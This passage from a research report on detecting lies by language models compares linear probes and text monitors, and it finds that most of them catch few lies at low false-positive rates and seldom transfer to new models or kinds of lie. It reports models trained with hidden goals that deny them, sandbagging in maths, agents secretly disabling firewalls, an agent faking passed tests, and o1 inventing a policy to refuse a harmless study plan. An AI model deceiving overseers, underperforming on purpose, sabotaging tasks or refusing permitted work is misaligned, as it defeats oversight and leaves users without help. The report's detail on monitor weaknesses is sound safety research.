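| Role-play | The model drops the claim when told to stop role-playing |
| Trained reflex | The false answer follows the cue, whatever the listener believes |
| Strategic deception | The false answer appears when misleading the listener would serve some end, and disappears when it would not |

Resampling is the easiest test to run, but it can rule out only chance as the cause of a false answer. A model can repeat a sincere error every time, so ten identical false answers don't prove that it lied. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" more narrowly than this report does, for errors that persist whatever the random seed or sampling settings.

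**Asking neutrally** shows whether the model's answer changes once the pressure is gone. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), models rated how likely their own answers were to be correct. Low ratings identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a falsehood, and up to 0.89 when it had not. The ratings stayed low when the model rated its answer in a fresh conversation, without the original instruction. The signal was weaker for some models trained to answer falsely after an irrelevant trigger, such as an informal greeting. Those models rated their false answers as likely to be correct, which could mean that their beliefs had changed or that a trained reflex also affected the ratings.

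Smith and colleagues point out a more basic limit of neutral questions. A model that is keeping up a lie may also lie about its beliefs when asked in the same conversation, but if it is asked outside that conversation, it may no longer believe what it believed then. Consistent answers across many phrasings and settings make it more likely that a belief is stable, but they can't fully rule out either problem.

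Testers can change the incentive or the audience to help distinguish deception from other explanations. Shi and colleagues imagined a model making a false claim about a supplement for anxiety. The tester could ask again as a user who hopes the supplement is useless. If the model still praises the evidence, it is probably just wrong. If it now calls the evidence weak, it is probably agreeing with whoever is asking. Strategic deception becomes the better explanation if the model makes the claim only when the user's false belief would help it reach some objective, such as keeping the user engaged. However, the model may treat each new incentive as a prompt to play another role, so one comparison is rarely enough.

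Researchers can test for a belief without asking about it by **checking whether it guides the model's other behaviour**. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or that the user was a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The model trained to believe the user was a woman used the feminine forms. Across a range of such tasks, models built on one Qwen model acted on the trained belief 60% of the time, and those built on a newer one did so 78% of the time. Even a firm belief would not give 100%, because some tasks have good answers that don't use it. An older model that other researchers had trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time, so there is much less reason to count its denials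 as lies.

Agents provide more evidence of this kind than chatbots because they act as well as talk. If an agent disables a failing test and then reports that all tests passed, its action is some evidence that it knew about the failure.

### How often is the cause innocent?

The label reviews, faulty answer keys and role-play experiments are strong evidence that researchers' collections of lies include innocent and ambiguous cases. They do not show that most of the disputed cases are innocent, because a label that two judges disagree about may still be correct.

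There is more direct evidence about one kind of discrepancy, between what a model did and what it later reports. OpenAI trained models to write "confessions", separate reports on how well they had followed their instructions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes the errors in these reports as typically benign and due to honest confusion. On its alignment blog, OpenAI adds that models were more likely to fail to confess when the original failure came from genuine confusion than when the misbehaviour was intentional. These results come from test settings and models trained to confess, so they may not hold for other models in ordinary use.

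The claim that most discrepancies in ordinary use are innocent is still an assumption, because none of these studies took a random sample of discrepancies from real traffic and established the cause of each. The assumption is reasonable for chatbots, because users often ask for fiction and factual errors are common, but it is less safe for agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite incidents from recent months in which agents escaped their test environments, broke into company and government systems and tried to mislead people, seemingly aware that their overseers would object. Agents doing office work or writing code also get fewer requests for fiction, so estimating the mix of causes from chat traffic could understate how many of their flags are due to deception.

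## How many lies do existing probes catch at a fixed false-positive rate?

Published tests of probes often report recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The results range from 96% of deceptive replies in one study to 19% of deceptive agent runs in another. The tests used different models, honest comparison cases and units, so their results can't be ranked directly. At any of these recall rates, most flags would be wrong if only 1 case in 1,000 were deceptive.

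### How a linear probe learns

Training a linear probe means finding good values for the weights w and the constant b in the score it gives each token, s = w·h + b. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this by minimising

loss = average of log(1 + e^(−y·s))

over the training examples, where y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. A deceptive example that scores +2 contributes 0.13 to the average, and one that scores −2 contributes 2.13. A probe that gives every example a score of 0 has a loss of 0.69. If training can't get a layer's loss much below that, the probe has found almost nothing useful there.

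The training examples determine what the probe learns to detect. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used contrasting pairs. According to Cooney and colleagues, each pair contains the same factual statement, once after a system prompt that encourages honesty and once after one that encourages deception. The statement is cut off five words before its end, and the probe trains on the activations at the last five tokens before the cut. Because the statement is the same in both cases, the probe can't succeed by recognising false sentences. It has to use whatever the system prompt changed inside the model, which might be an intention to deceive or just a trace of having read the word "deceptive".

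The choice of contrast matters a lot. The same paper includes a probe built from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", with "Yes" and "No" as the contrasting answers. This probe scored 0.196 in the role-play test by von Klinski and colleagues.

### How honest text sets the threshold

The probe scores every token of a reply, excluding any written reasoning, and averages the scores. To choose a threshold, researchers run the probe on ordinary replies they assume are honest, often from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. With 1,000 such replies, they set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so the probe flags ten of them, or 1%.

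The 1% false-positive rate therefore describes everyday chat, not honest role-play or fiction. It is also an estimate. If 10 of 1,000 honest replies score above the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a probe with 87% recall would have a precision of 15% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end.

With fewer than 100 honest cases, a single false flag puts the false-positive rate above 1%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no recall at a 1% false-positive rate for test sets that small.

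### One probe, three recall figures

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned earlier, which reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Two later groups repeated it on the paper's role-playing set and got lower numbers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which used Llama 3.3 70B and 1,000 Alpaca replies, reports an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7%, and describes this as matching the original. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

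The code set the threshold incorrectly. The paper's method is to average the scores within each calibration reply and use the value that 1% of those averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies, took the value that 1% of individual token scores exceed, and compared whole-reply averages with it.

Recall fell after the correction, so the corrected threshold must be higher than the old one. The old threshold therefore flagged more than 1% of the everyday replies, and the 96% recall was measured at an unknown false-positive rate above 1%.

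Short replies could cause an error in this direction. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 honest replies have 100 tokens each and low scores, while the other 20 have three tokens each and high scores. The short replies supply only 60 of the 98,060 tokens, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens, but that threshold would flag all 20 of them, or 2% of the honest replies. This explanation is a guess, since Cooney and colleagues report only the effect.

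Of the three figures, 73.2% is the safest to quote, because Cooney and colleagues checked the step that produces the threshold. It still isn't very firm, as they note the original paper's warning that recall could change greatly with small choices, such as which layer the probe reads.

AUROC would not have revealed the mistake, because it doesn't involve a threshold. Probes with similar AUROCs can also perform very differently at a fixed false-positive rate. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, two probes tested on the same data have AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968, but at a 1% false-positive rate one catches 39.8% of the positive cases and the other 68.4%. A third probe, with an AUROC of 0.996, catches 94.4%.

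### AgentDecept: recall per run, false positives per turn

The *AgentDecept* probe for falsified reports has an AUROC of 0.979, but it catches 56.8% of them at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%.

The researchers fed transcripts of finished runs by Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on activations from one layer of that model. The probe therefore detects signs of falsification that GLM-4.7-Flash represents as it processes the transcript. It has no access to the activations of the agent that wrote the report, so it can't use anything that Gemini represented internally but left out of the text. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the labels by judging each run three times against the record of what the agent had done.

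The test set has 37 falsifying runs and 295 others. The probe caught 7 of the 37 at the 1% false-positive setting, 21 (56.8%) at 2% and all 37 at 5%. With so few runs, the true catch rate at the 2% setting could plausibly be anything from about 41% to 71%.

The mismatch between recall per run and false positives per turn is a bigger problem. A run's score is the highest score of any token in it, so one falsely flagged turn flags the whole run. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. At a false-positive rate of 2% per turn, the probe would flag about 28% of honest 16-turn runs if its errors were independent. It could flag as few as 2% if all the errors fell in a few runs, and as many as 32% if no run had more than one error.

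If 1 run in 1,000 were falsified, precision would be 2.8% in the most favorable of these cases and 0.2% if errors were independent. Treating "56.8% at 2%" as two rates for the same unit gives 2.8%, which could be more than ten times too high.

### The FIBS probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on a much larger dataset, FIBS, which has 163,016 transcripts, half of them deceptive. About three quarters are existing conversations with a question added at the end. For example, after an assistant has given a deceptive answer, the user asks, "Did you answer accurately?" The final reply is deceptive if the assistant says "Yes" and honest if it says "No". A probe that only detected the earlier false answer would get half of these cases wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using another model's judgements as the reference.

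They tested the probes on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computing tasks in which some agents have secret instructions to do something extra. Each scenario had 25 honest runs and 25 runs with a secret task. After every step they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran the probe twice, once with the answer "No." filled in and once with "Yes." The step's score is the difference between the two results. Once the secret task has begun, "No." is false at every later step, so it makes sense that they count all of those steps as deceptive, including ones that only advance the user's task.

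The best AUROC was 0.987. On the largest Qwen model, a probe that tracks how activations vary together across the tokens caught 73.0% of deceptive steps at a 1% false-positive rate. The same design caught 64.5% on Kimi K3 but only 29.1% on Nemotron-3 Ultra. A set of simple linear probes did best on Nemotron, catching 45.6%, but caught only 16.4% on Kimi K3. The best results for each model therefore slightly overstate what a developer could expect, because the developer would have to choose a probe before seeing the test results.

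They also compared this covariance probe with text monitors on BashArena, a second agent benchmark. On steps that both detectors scored, again with the largest Qwen model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.980 and a monitor based on Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.976. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 73% of deceptive steps and the monitor caught 35%, so detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ by a factor of two in recall.

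In both benchmarks, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data itself, at the score that 1% of the honest steps reached. This is a fair way to compare detectors, since it holds them all to the same false-positive rate. But because they chose the thresholds to produce that rate, it is no evidence that a threshold chosen beforehand would produce 1% on new data.

In another experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of honest transcripts held out from FIBS, then applied them to multiple-choice answers that a hint had influenced. The neural-network probe that reads six layers at once flagged between 0% and 7% of honest answers on the larger models, but on the two smallest models, that probe and the covariance probe flagged between 20% and 97%. They conclude that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use and that more research is needed on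 how to fit probes into a monitoring system.

### What the rates mean at 1 in 1,000

The next table converts recall at a 1% false-positive rate into precision, assuming that 1 reply or step in 1,000 is deceptive. It leaves out *AgentDecept* because that benchmark's two rates use different units.

| Test | Model | Honest cases behind the threshold | Unit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
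| Role-playing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Everyday chat, pooled tokens | Reply | 96% | 8.8% |
| Role-playing, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | Llama 3.3 70B | 1,000 everyday chat replies | Reply | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Role-playing, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Everyday chat, whole replies | Reply | 73.2% | 6.8% |
| SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues (covariance probe) | Qwen3.5-397B | 16,896 test steps | Step | 73.0% | 6.8% |
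| SHADE-Arena, same probe design | Nemotron-3 Ultra | 25,120 test steps | Step | 29.1% | 2.8% |
| BashArena, same probe design | Kimi K3 | About 18,000 test steps | Step | 92% | 8.4% |

The 8.8% in the first row is too high, because the actual false-positive rate was above 1%. Even at 8.8%, there would be more than ten false flags for each true one, and at the corrected figure there would be nearly fourteen.

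In the SHADE-Arena test on the largest Qwen model, 22% of the steps are deceptive, so the probe's precision is about 95%. The drop from 95% to 6.8% comes entirely from the lower base rate.

A base rate of 1 in 1,000 steps is also a different assumption from 1 in 1,000 replies or runs. The largest Qwen model's honest SHADE-Arena runs average about 31 steps, so a 1% false-positive rate per step would falsely flag about 27% of them at least once if errors were independent. Its honest BashArena runs average about 78 steps, so the same rate would flag about 54% of them. Both percentages would be lower if errors clustered within runs.

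### Why fewer false positives matter more than higher recall

As with the invented detector earlier, reducing false positives can raise these probes' precision much more than improving recall, which can't go above 100%. If the probe with 73.2% recall caught every lie, its precision would rise only from 6.8% to 9.1%. If it kept its recall and its false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, its precision would be 42%. None of the probes in the table has a published recall at a false-positive rate that low.

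Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false positives, and it costs some recall. For the covariance probe on the largest Qwen model, Hollinsworth and colleagues give recall at three settings. The other columns apply those rates to a million steps, of which 1,000 are deceptive:

| False-positive rate | Recall | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.6% | 936 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
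| 2% | 83.3% | 833 | 19,980 | 4.0% |
| 1% | 73.0% | 730 | 9,990 | 6.8% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% loses 206 true flags and removes almost 40,000 false ones. That looks worthwhile for anyone who has to read the flags, unless a missed deception would be extremely harmful.

Lowering the false-positive rate isn't always a good trade. When the rate falls from 2% to 1%, the *AgentDecept* probe catches 7 runs instead of 21. It loses two thirds of its true flags but only half of its false ones, so the stricter setting might have lower precision. With so few runs caught, the difference could be chance, but it shows why a strict threshold can't substitute for a probe that separates the two groups well.

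Testing at stricter settings also takes many more honest cases. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a calibration set of 1,000 honest chat replies would contain only one false flag. Showing with 95% confidence that a probe's true rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent honest replies, even if the probe flagged none of them. Steps from the same run aren't independent, so the 16,896 honest steps in the SHADE-Arena test provide less evidence than the same number of independent steps would.

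### Which studies report precision?

None of the three main probe studies reports precision as a main result. Cooney and colleagues mostly report balanced accuracy, which does not depend on the base rate. *AgentDecept* reports AUROC and recall at several false-positive rates, as do Hollinsworth and colleagues.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that probes aimed at particular kinds of deception can reduce the burden of false positives and achieve higher precision on the most serious threats. It cites a rise in AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on one dataset. The argument is plausible, but AUROC doesn't determine how many false positives a probe would produce at a practical threshold.

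OpenAI estimated the GPT-5 text monitor's precision at 81%, though only on its internal dataset. Probe researchers could estimate precision for a range of assumed base rates without new experiments, as long as they measure recall and false positives on the same unit.

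## Do those accuracy figures hold for new kinds of lie, other models and real use?

The accuracy figures mostly do not hold. Detectors that do well on lies like those in their training data tend to do much worse on other lies, and a probe design that works on one model can fail on another. The FIBS probes are a partial exception. Few figures from real use are public, and those give a much clearer picture of how often monitors flag something than of how often the flags are right.

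### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Researchers get most of their test lies by telling a model to lie. Auditors worry more about a model that lies because of something it learned in training, so Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on both kinds of lie.

To test detectors on lies told under instruction, Cooney and colleagues put trivia questions to 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They used 64 system prompts that called for honesty and 64 that called for lying, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. However, the researchers trained new probes for each model, so the result supports their training method but gives no reason to think that a probe trained on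 one model would work on another.

To study lies that come from training, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms by training seven hidden behaviours into two versions of Qwen. They dropped one combination because it didn't lie consistently enough. One organism invents citations when asked about AI safety, and another quietly favours itself in comparisons with rival models. To make each organism, they wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and how to answer questions about it. They collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, had a second model make small corrections, and then trained the original model on the replies with the prompt removed. They then asked each organism about its behaviour and discarded any denial whose written reasoning showed no clear sign that the model knew the denial was false.

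The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did far worse on these lies. The figures are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

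A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the probe flagged lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. A probe scoring 0.50 would flag both equally often.

AUROC fell less, and much of the gap is probably due to the strict threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set to flag 1% of everyday chat. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest answers would catch about 8.5% of the lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. So the probe's scores still help to tell which denials are lies, but too little to be of much use at a low false-positive rate.

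The monitor that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The test favours this monitor, though, because Cooney and colleagues used the same reasoning to decide which denials to keep. That would have excluded any model that kept its goal out of its reasoning, which is the kind a reasoning monitor is most likely to miss.

The trained lies also differ from the trivia lies in being about the model's own behaviour. To separate the effect of this new subject from that of training, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender-secret instructions to ordinary models as a system prompt, with no training. The Goldowsky-Dill design and the unrelated questions did about as badly as before, so the new subject was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that it works on this subject and that the training lowers its score.

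### What detectors learn from their examples

Hopkins and colleagues found a similar drop without using hidden goals. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings, including chess puzzles in which a model would be shut down for playing too well. They trained Gemma models on half of the lie types to judge whether a reply was a lie, and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. On those other types, the trained detector barely beat an untrained model with a good prompt. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and longer training didn't help.

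Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. Training on a model's denials that it could draw pictures out of text characters helped with the chess puzzles, where the model also understates its ability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. A sycophancy detector may have learned only to recognise agreement, in which case it could also flag a model for agreeing with a user who is right.

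Larger models often did better with no special training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues just asked it about the lies. Some of these lies are easy for a reader to spot, because the system prompt in the debate scenarios openly orders the model to lie. The relabelling exercise by Hopkins and colleagues also showed that the labels are unreliable, which could lower every detector's scores on the harder types of lie.

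Probes depend on their examples in the same way. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the tokens, the factual statements and the pair of honest and dishonest instructions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other single factor accounted for more than 3%. Probes trained with the standard instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. Yet when the researchers trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained information that separated lies from honest answers in these datasets, but the general-purpose probe mostly failed to detect it.

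The paper's remedy is to match the probe to the kind of lie. The researchers wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and exaggeration. Picking the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, but they picked them after seeing the results, so that figure is an upper limit. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the specialisation isn't just luck. But on artificial tests of the 16 kinds, the matching probe ranked in the top three for only eight. A developer who can't say in advance which kind of lie to look for would do better to expect 0.721, the mean AUROC for the best single probe chosen on separate data.

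### The Aletheia competition

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by three families of models in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. The fullest account comes from one of the competitors, EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month and lost first place on the last day. The organisers supplied several standard detectors as baselines, and their AUROCs varied widely between the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus:

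| Baseline | Model | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | Qwen 3.5 | 0.964 | 0.526 |
| Text monitor | Gemma 3 | 0.949 | 0.530 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | Qwen 3.5 | 0.989 | 0.480 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | Nemotron 3 Super | 0.479 | 0.507 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Qwen 3.5 | 0.854 | 0.495 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Gemma 3 | 0.338 | 0.705 |

The follow-up probe was almost perfect on Qwen but no better than guessing on Nemotron, even though the dataset was the same. On Gemma, the Did-You-Lie probe ranked honest answers above lies on one dataset and did the reverse on the other.

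After the contest, EleutherAI ran its five remaining linear probes on a larger collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset, but each also scored lies lower than honest answers on at least one dataset unlike its training data, by a statistically significant margin. Testing on enough datasets could produce one or two such inversions by chance, but it would be surprising for all five probes to have one. An inverted probe is worse than useless to an auditor, because raising the threshold clears the lies first and leaves honest answers flagged.

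EleutherAI's own entry relied mainly on a text monitor, a small Qwen model. The monitor first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then rewrote that reply as a list of factual claims and judged whether it was honest or deceptive. The monitor alone scored a mean AUROC of 0.926, and adding signals from inside the suspect model raised this only to 0.945.

That result is impressive, but much of the method is fact-checking. The monitor's instructions were to call a reply deceptive if it confidently stated even one false claim, so an honest mistake would count too. In another experiment, EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired them all with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie only for the questions Gemma could answer. Its wording gave no clue to which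 those were, yet three monitors separated the lies from the truth with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the monitor could answer the question itself predicted the lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. So the monitors were apparently using their own ability to answer a question to guess whether Gemma could. This works because models learn from much the same text, but it will fail whenever the monitor can answer a question that the model it is checking can't.

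### A stronger probe on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues had built and one of their own, Bird Labs. They trained their six-layer probe on the FIBS data separately for each organism, and asked the organism about a goal it had, where a denial is a lie, and about goals it didn't have, where a denial is honest. They removed the written reasoning, appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers.

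| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | AUROC of the model's own answer | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
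| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforming in maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise that the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms. But the median recall, shown in the last column, was only 40%, and the detector missed five out of six lies from the self-promotion organism despite an AUROC of 90%. At 40% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by 20. If an auditor expected one denial in ten to be false, a flag would raise the probability that a denial was false to about 69%.

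The third column uses how strongly the model leans towards admitting or denying a lie when someone asks whether it responded truthfully. This method doesn't need a trained probe. The median AUROC is 0.91 for both methods, so the probe adds little overall on these organisms.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement only reflects different metrics. The Did-You-Lie probe's headline figure of 0.65 is a balanced accuracy at a threshold set on everyday chat, while the FIBS figures are AUROCs, and the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC was 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues also made a closer comparison on the seven shared organisms, using honest answers to control questions as the non-deceptive class. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. They left in the written reasoning, which often states the goal outright, so 0.94 probably overstates how well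 their probe would do on an organism whose reasoning reveals less.

**Probe size** explains about half, and possibly all, of the remaining gap of 0.19. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple linear probes on FIBS, each reading a single layer, and the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. The larger design therefore accounts for about 0.09 of the gap when compared with probes on the best layer, and all of it when compared with probes on the worst.

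The training data could explain some of the rest. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on lies about which country a city is in, whereas FIBS has 28 families of transcripts. But the follow-up questions, the honest comparison cases and the versions of Qwen also differed, and nobody has separated their effects. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that more data helped when they tested probes on agents, although the gains from the last 100,000 or so transcripts were mostly below 0.03.

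Whether **the organism holds the belief** matters most for the maths organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this organism may not believe it has the goal until an example of the behaviour appears in the conversation. But such an example raised the AUROC on all eight organisms, so a reminder seems to help in general. A missing belief also looks like an incomplete explanation given the other readings. On the maths organism, the model's own answer (0.72) and an activation oracle (0.80) both did better than the probe. On the two gender organisms, the oracle scored 0.98 and 0.99 while the probe scored 0.83 and 0.81, so at least there, the activations contained information that the probe missed.

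The FIBS probes did best on lies that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China sometimes repeat official positions that are false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six such models 90 politically sensitive questions. Every probe design had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is good evidence of transfer to a new kind of falsehood, but the test was easier than real traffic. A second model graded the answers for falsehood from 0 to 100, and the researchers dropped answers that scored between 10 and 90. The grades measure only whether an answer was false, so counting the false answers as lies assumes that the models knew they were false.

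### A goal that comes and goes

Bird Labs is a fictional company that rents out computing power. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend it whenever the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer, and to behave like the original model when the prompt marked them as a free user. In testing, the trained model recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 relevant questions from enterprise customers and on none of 159 from free users. It denied to both groups that it had a hidden goal.

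Set to a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, about the same as for honest answers. The difference came from a single line of the system prompt.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the training gave the model two personas, and that the one that talks to free users doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, its denials to free users were sincere, and the probe would have made a false accusation by flagging them. The probe still scored those denials as slightly more deceptive than the model's other honest answers (AUROC 0.75), so some trace of the goal may remain.

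Either way, an auditor who questioned only the free persona would find almost nothing, even though the same model was steering other customers towards Bird Labs. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore think ambitious audits before release will have to wait until researchers understand personas better.

### Why honest text sets detectors off

So far the comparison has mostly been between lies and honest answers to similar questions. Real traffic also contains fiction, code, arithmetic and role-play, which probes often flag. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also cites a 2024 test in which an older probe design seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. A probe like that would catch most lies, since lying isn't recalling facts either, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary work.

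In another of their examples, the system prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who should play down problems, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies did not flag it. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may flag honest answers when the role calls for a lie. This would help explain why honest answers tended to score higher than lies on the dataset that the example comes from, where the probe's AUROC was 0.374.

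Text monitors have similar trouble with agents. In the BashArena tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, some agents had secret instructions to switch off a firewall. But 610 of the 628 ordinary tasks involved a database that the agent could reach only by changing the firewall's settings, and some honest agents briefly disabled the firewall while looking for a fault. Almost all the honest steps that the labelling model wrongly labelled as sabotage were of this kind.

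A threshold set on simple chat makes these errors worse because it stays fixed when the scores shift. Suppose that scores for honest chat replies follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%. If honest replies in harder traffic score one standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold flags about 9% of them. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a recall of 80%, precision would fall from 7.4% to under 1%. If the scores shift downwards instead, the false positives disappear, but the detector also misses many of the lies.

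The Aletheia baselines suggest how much a badly placed threshold can reduce accuracy. On Iris, one of the probes for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of 0.635. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.854 and a balanced accuracy of 0.500, so at its threshold it flagged lies and honest answers at the same rate. A developer would have to reset the threshold on honest examples from the traffic being monitored, and check it again when the model or the traffic changed.

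### What is known from real traffic?

The most relevant figures come from OpenAI (2024), the system card for the reasoning model o1. A monitor based on GPT-4o read both the reasoning and the final answer, and flagged 180 of 102,443 responses, or just under 0.2%. The prompts were synthetic imitations of ChatGPT conversations, so even these figures don't measure real use. The card also attributes the responses to o1-preview in one sentence and to o1 in the next.

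OpenAI grouped the flags by the reasons that the monitor gave:

| Reason for the flag | Flags | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented a policy and withheld information because of it | 91 | 51% |
| The model made something up and its reasoning suggested that it knew | 43 | 24% |
| Other, which OpenAI calls relatively harmless | 46 | 26% |

In one case from the largest group, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned its way to the conclusion that this would be cheating, and refused. OpenAI writes that it doesn't consider this deception per se, although the monitor's definition covers it. If only knowing fabrications count as deception, at most 24% of the flags were correct. Many of those fabrications were references that the model couldn't look up. OpenAI found no case of the model deceiving a user for any reason other than satisfying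 the request, so the monitor's precision for strategic deception in that sense was zero.

The monitor had been 92% accurate on a small test set. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses to the synthetic prompts, it would have raised about 8,000 flags instead of 180, so its false-positive rate on those prompts must have been below 0.2%. Either its errors in the test were mostly missed deceptions, or the honest cases in the test were much harder than the synthetic prompts.

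The later GPT-5 figures are also hard to reconcile. If half of OpenAI's internal dataset was deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. But the monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in representative conversations, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 2.1%. Either fewer than about 10% of the cases in the internal dataset were deceptive, or its honest cases were harder to classify correctly than those in ordinary traffic. The precision on ordinary traffic could therefore be higher or lower than 81%.

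OpenAI has continued these measurements with newer models. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking adds two behaviours to the list: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Such additions can change the total rate of "deception" even if the model's honesty stays the same.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) comes closer to real use. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and scored the replies with an automated monitor. Some kinds of deception were more common than with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and others were less common. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing the identifying details produced false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. It doesn't explain how, but one possibility is that the monitor flags a name or date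 in the reply as fabricated because the matching detail was removed from the conversation. OpenAI also warns of meaningful bias in the estimates, because GPT-5.4 Thinking's rates differed between its original replies and newly generated ones.

These figures don't include human checks of whether a sample of flags from live traffic was correct. The nearest example of such a check comes from computer security. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that watches AI agents inside a company for attacks and leaks and passes suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false positives. The other 17% were real but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security staff testing its defences.

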